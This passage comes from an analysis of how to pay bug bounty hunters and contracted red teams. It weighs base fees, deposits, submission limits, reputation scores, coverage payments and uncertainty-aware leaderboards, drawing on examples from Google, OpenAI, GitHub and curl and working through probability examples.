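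Google had earlier tied its payments more closely to impact, with the 2024 rewards and then with its 2025 bounty for AI products, which pays most for attacks that harm users' accounts or data. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI also raised its rewards in November, when the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. A multiplier for well-documented reports and a loyalty bonus for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

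OpenAI will also run short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing new features, much as Maillart and colleagues recommended. GitHub cut its public rates and OpenAI raised its own, but both now pay more to people with a good record. Neither announcement includes evidence that this turns up more severe flaws.

### What the remedies have behind them

Google's before-and-after data supports higher pay for chosen targets, but the other common remedies rely mostly on reasoning and the experience of a few organisations.

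A base fee with a bonus for severe findings protects testers from bad luck. Bounty income is often too low to support steady work. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* summarises a study of older data in which the seven most productive hunters in Facebook's bounty averaged $34,255 a year, and the top six across 61 HackerOne programmes averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits sells security consulting, so it has an interest in making bounties look unattractive, but income from curl's bounty was also low. Its most successful hunter won 25 of the first 69 awards and earned $29,620 in about five and a half years.

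Suppose a tester makes an average of 0.2 severe findings per engagement. A base fee of $5,000 plus $10,000 for each severe finding pays $7,000 on average. A pure bounty would have to offer $35,000 per severe finding to match that, and the tester would earn nothing from 82% of engagements. But the base fee weakens the reward for skill. Doubling the rate of severe findings would earn the tester an average of $2,000 more per engagement with the base fee and $7,000 more without it. The study that Trail of Bits summarises recommends grants for talented hunters even if they find nothing. Google has offered grants too, but Wang and colleagues excluded the bugs found through them, so the Google results don't show whether grants work.

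Deposits would make worthless reports unprofitable. If a tester pays a deposit D, gets it back when the report is real, and earns a reward R as well, then submitting pays only when the chance that reviewers accept the report is above

D / (R + D)

With a $10 refundable deposit and a $500 reward, a tester breaks even if about 2% of their reports pass. Someone whose reports pass 1% of the time would lose about $5 on each, while the deposit would matter little to someone who is right half the time. Stenberg decided against charging curl's reporters because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee might keep out people with real findings. A deposit would also do little to reduce the large number of accurate but trivial reports now being sent. Anthropic's service sent curl 45 reports, and 41 described real problems, so Anthropic would have got nearly all of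 its money back if curl had refunded deposits for ordinary bugs.

Limiting submissions reduces volume directly by making testers choose their best reports. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a similar limit at curl, where each contributor can have only two proposed code changes open at a time. But testers may not know which of their findings is the severe one. A tester who can't tell ten findings apart and may submit only four has a 60% chance of leaving out the one that matters. A limit should therefore not apply to findings that come with a working demonstration of severe harm. People can also get around a limit by opening new accounts.

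New accounts are also a problem for reputation scores. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a programme rejects a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found that this hardly deterred newcomers, who could return under another name the next week. A score deters abuse only if a new account is worth less than an old one with a few bad marks. GitHub's limit has that effect, but four reports are too few to judge anyone. If 15% of a newcomer's reports are real, which was curl's usual rate, there is a 52% chance that the first four will all be invalid. Strict limits could drive away productive newcomers like the one who helped Google.

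Averaging a tester's record over several years makes a lucky week count for less and rewards testers for staying honest. But it is a slow way to compare testers on severe findings. At 0.2 severe findings per engagement, confirming that one tester is twice as good as another would take about 114 engagements each. A company can reasonably use a long record to decide whom to invite and whose reports to read first, but it should be careful about using one to multiply anyone's pay.

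Paying testers for documented coverage rewards the work that makes a report informative even when it finds no flaws. The company could list 30 combinations of component and harm, such as theft through the payment agent's link to the bank, and pay $200 for each one that the tester examines and records in enough detail for someone else to repeat. The obvious way to cheat is to record checks that were never made. If a tester fakes ten of the 30 records, a reviewer who checks five at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one fake. The company could also plant flaws in some of the areas to test how well the tester searched them.

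This remedy has the least evidence behind it, because there seem to be no trials comparing coverage payments with bounties. It suits a contracted red team better than a public bounty, where thousands of people could each claim to have tested the same things. A sensible contract for North or South might combine a base fee for agreed coverage with a large bonus for each severe finding, with severity rated by someone who hasn't seen the team's own rating. The contract could pay nothing extra for low-severity findings but still require the team to report them, since the team might otherwise withhold them.

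### Leaderboards that show uncertainty

A contest that rewards only first place, like a single top prize, can favor gamblers over testers who do better on average. For example, one steady tester might always score 100 points, while 20 gamblers each have a 10% chance of scoring 500 and otherwise score nothing. The steady tester averages twice as many points as any gambler, but wins only if all 20 fail, which happens 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The other 88% of the time, a weaker tester tops the leaderboard.

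Permanent leaderboards have a related problem because short records produce the most extreme rates. The table below shows four invented testers. The adjusted rates use the earlier correction for luck, with a prior equivalent to one severe finding in five engagements.

| Tester | Engagements | Severe findings | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.93 |
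| B | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| C | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.003 to 0.41 |

A has the highest raw rate, but from a single engagement. The adjusted rates put B ahead of C, but the chance that B is really better is only 58%, so a leaderboard should print the ranges and show B and C as tied. A company that must avoid hiring a weak tester might instead sort by the bottom of the range, which puts C first. That method favours testers with long records, so newcomers need another way to get work, such as a test on planted flaws.

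The leaderboard should also list each target's age and the hours each tester spent, or it will mostly reward people who start on a target early and spend many hours on it. It should count severe findings per unit of effort, after independent review, and leave minor findings out of the score. It should also include testers who found nothing. Leaving them out would make everyone look better than they are and make the average used to correct for luck too high.
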